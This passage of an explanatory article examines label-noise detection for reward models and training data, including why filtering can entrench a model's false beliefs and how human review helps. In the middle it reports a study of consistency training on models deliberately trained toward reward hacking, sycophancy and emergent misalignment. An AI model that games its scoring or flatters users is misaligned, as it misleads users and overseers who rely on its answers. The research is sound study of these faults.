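The better reward models also produced safer language models. On one test of toxic answers to adversarial prompts, the safety score of a model based on Qwen3-8B rose from 0.29 with ordinary reward training to 0.52 with CleanRM. But in these experiments, "clean" meant the original label before artificial flipping. The method covers ratings of single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between responses to future work.

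### Labels that correct the model

A detector can't distinguish a label that corrects a false belief from one that contradicts a true belief. If the model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a filter that removes conflicting labels would remove the label "Canberra" and leave the false belief in place.

The opening example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose all the questions are yes-or-no, and the detector flags the 490 correct labels because the model has a false belief about each of those questions. The detector misses 40 wrong labels because the model already believes them. The model is then wrong on 530 questions before training. Suppose also that it learns every label it trains on and keeps its old beliefs about the other questions.

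| What happens to the 650 flagged labels | Wrong labels in the training set | Questions the model gets wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They stay | 200 of 10,000 | 200 |
| The developer drops them | 40 of 9,350 | 530 |
| The model's answers replace them | 530 of 10,000 | 530 |
| A perfect reviewer corrects them | 40 of 10,000 | 40 |

Dropping the flagged labels was worse than doing nothing. The model is still wrong on all 530 questions it got wrong before, even though the share of wrong labels in the dataset fell from 2% to 0.4%.

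The result depends on whether the model or the supervisor is wrong more often. In the experiments with the confidence loss, the largest students were usually much more reliable than the smallest supervisors, so favoring the students' predictions over the supervisors' labels helped.

Consistency training provides some evidence that a model's own answers can entrench its faults. This method trains a model to agree with itself across samples or phrasings, usually without outside labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) applied seven such methods to 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. Some models exploited loopholes in how a task was scored (reward hacking), and others showed emergent misalignment, relied on misleading cues or were sycophantic. The sycophantic models had learned to confirm users' correct arithmetic and went on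 to confirm incorrect arithmetic too.

Most of the seven consistency training methods train the model on its own answers, often after selecting, revising or scoring them. Across all seven, training reduced emergent misalignment in 72% of 160 runs and reward hacking in 63% of 175, but sycophancy in only 25% of 174. Reliance on misleading cues fell in about half of the runs, about what chance would produce. One method, which trains the model to process a prompt the same way with and without a biasing cue, cut reward hacking by an average of 55 percentage points but raised sycophancy by 19.

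Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy is harder to remove than reward hacking because it is a stable habit. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed template of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied widely. If false beliefs behave similarly, training a model on its own answers might remove the false beliefs it holds inconsistently and strengthen those it always repeats.

The selection of answers seems to affect sycophancy. When Africa and Mani trained models on a single answer per prompt, without selecting or revising, sycophancy hardly changed. When an outside reward model selected the answers, reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell, but sycophancy still rose. Earlier training also made a large difference. In the Llama models, consistency training raised sycophancy by about 20 percentage points in the base versions but hardly changed it in the versions already trained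 to follow instructions.

This is indirect evidence about label filtering. The faults were artificial, and the experiments had no supervisor whose labels could have corrected them. They are most similar to relabelling, because in both cases the model trains on its own answers.

### Flags as a guide for reviewers

One reply to this objection is to use flags only to choose which labels a person checks, and let that person decide what to do with them. Low precision is then much easier to tolerate, because checking the 650 flagged labels finds 160 errors, while checking 650 random ones would find about 13. The reviewer would also keep a true label that corrects the model, as long as they recognise it as true.

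But the reviewer has to be quite accurate. In the opening example, a reviewer who is right 75% of the time would spoil about as many labels as they fixed. If the errors follow a pattern and only 20 of the 510 flagged labels are wrong, the reviewer has to be right 96% of the time to break even. Preference data may be a particular problem, because people in the Skywork test agreed with only about 70% of the labels that *didn't* conflict with the reward models.

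Requiring two reviewers to agree before changing a label would help. If each is right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they would correct 90 of the 160 wrong labels and wrongly change about 31 correct ones, leaving about 141 errors instead of 200. Their mistakes won't be independent if they share a popular misconception. Reviewers might also defer to the model, so the developer could show them both answers without revealing which is the model's and which is the supervisor's.

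Checking some unflagged labels shows whether the detector is missing a pattern. A random sample of 500 would contain about two errors in the original example, but nine or ten in the patterned one. The developer could also use the reviewed sample as the clean set for a method like CleanRM. Flagged labels would be less suitable, even after review, because the detector selected them for being unusual.

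For questions of taste, the developer can keep the disagreement in the data. If three of five reviewers prefer one response, the developer can train the reward model to predict a 60% chance that a reviewer prefers it, instead of treating the other two reviewers as mistaken.

Review helps least on questions that the reviewer can't answer either, which may be the ones where developers most want a capable model's help. When nobody can check a flagged label, developers can keep it and accept the supervisor's mistakes, or remove it and accept the model's. The better choice depends on whether the supervisor or the model is more reliable on similar questions that people can check.
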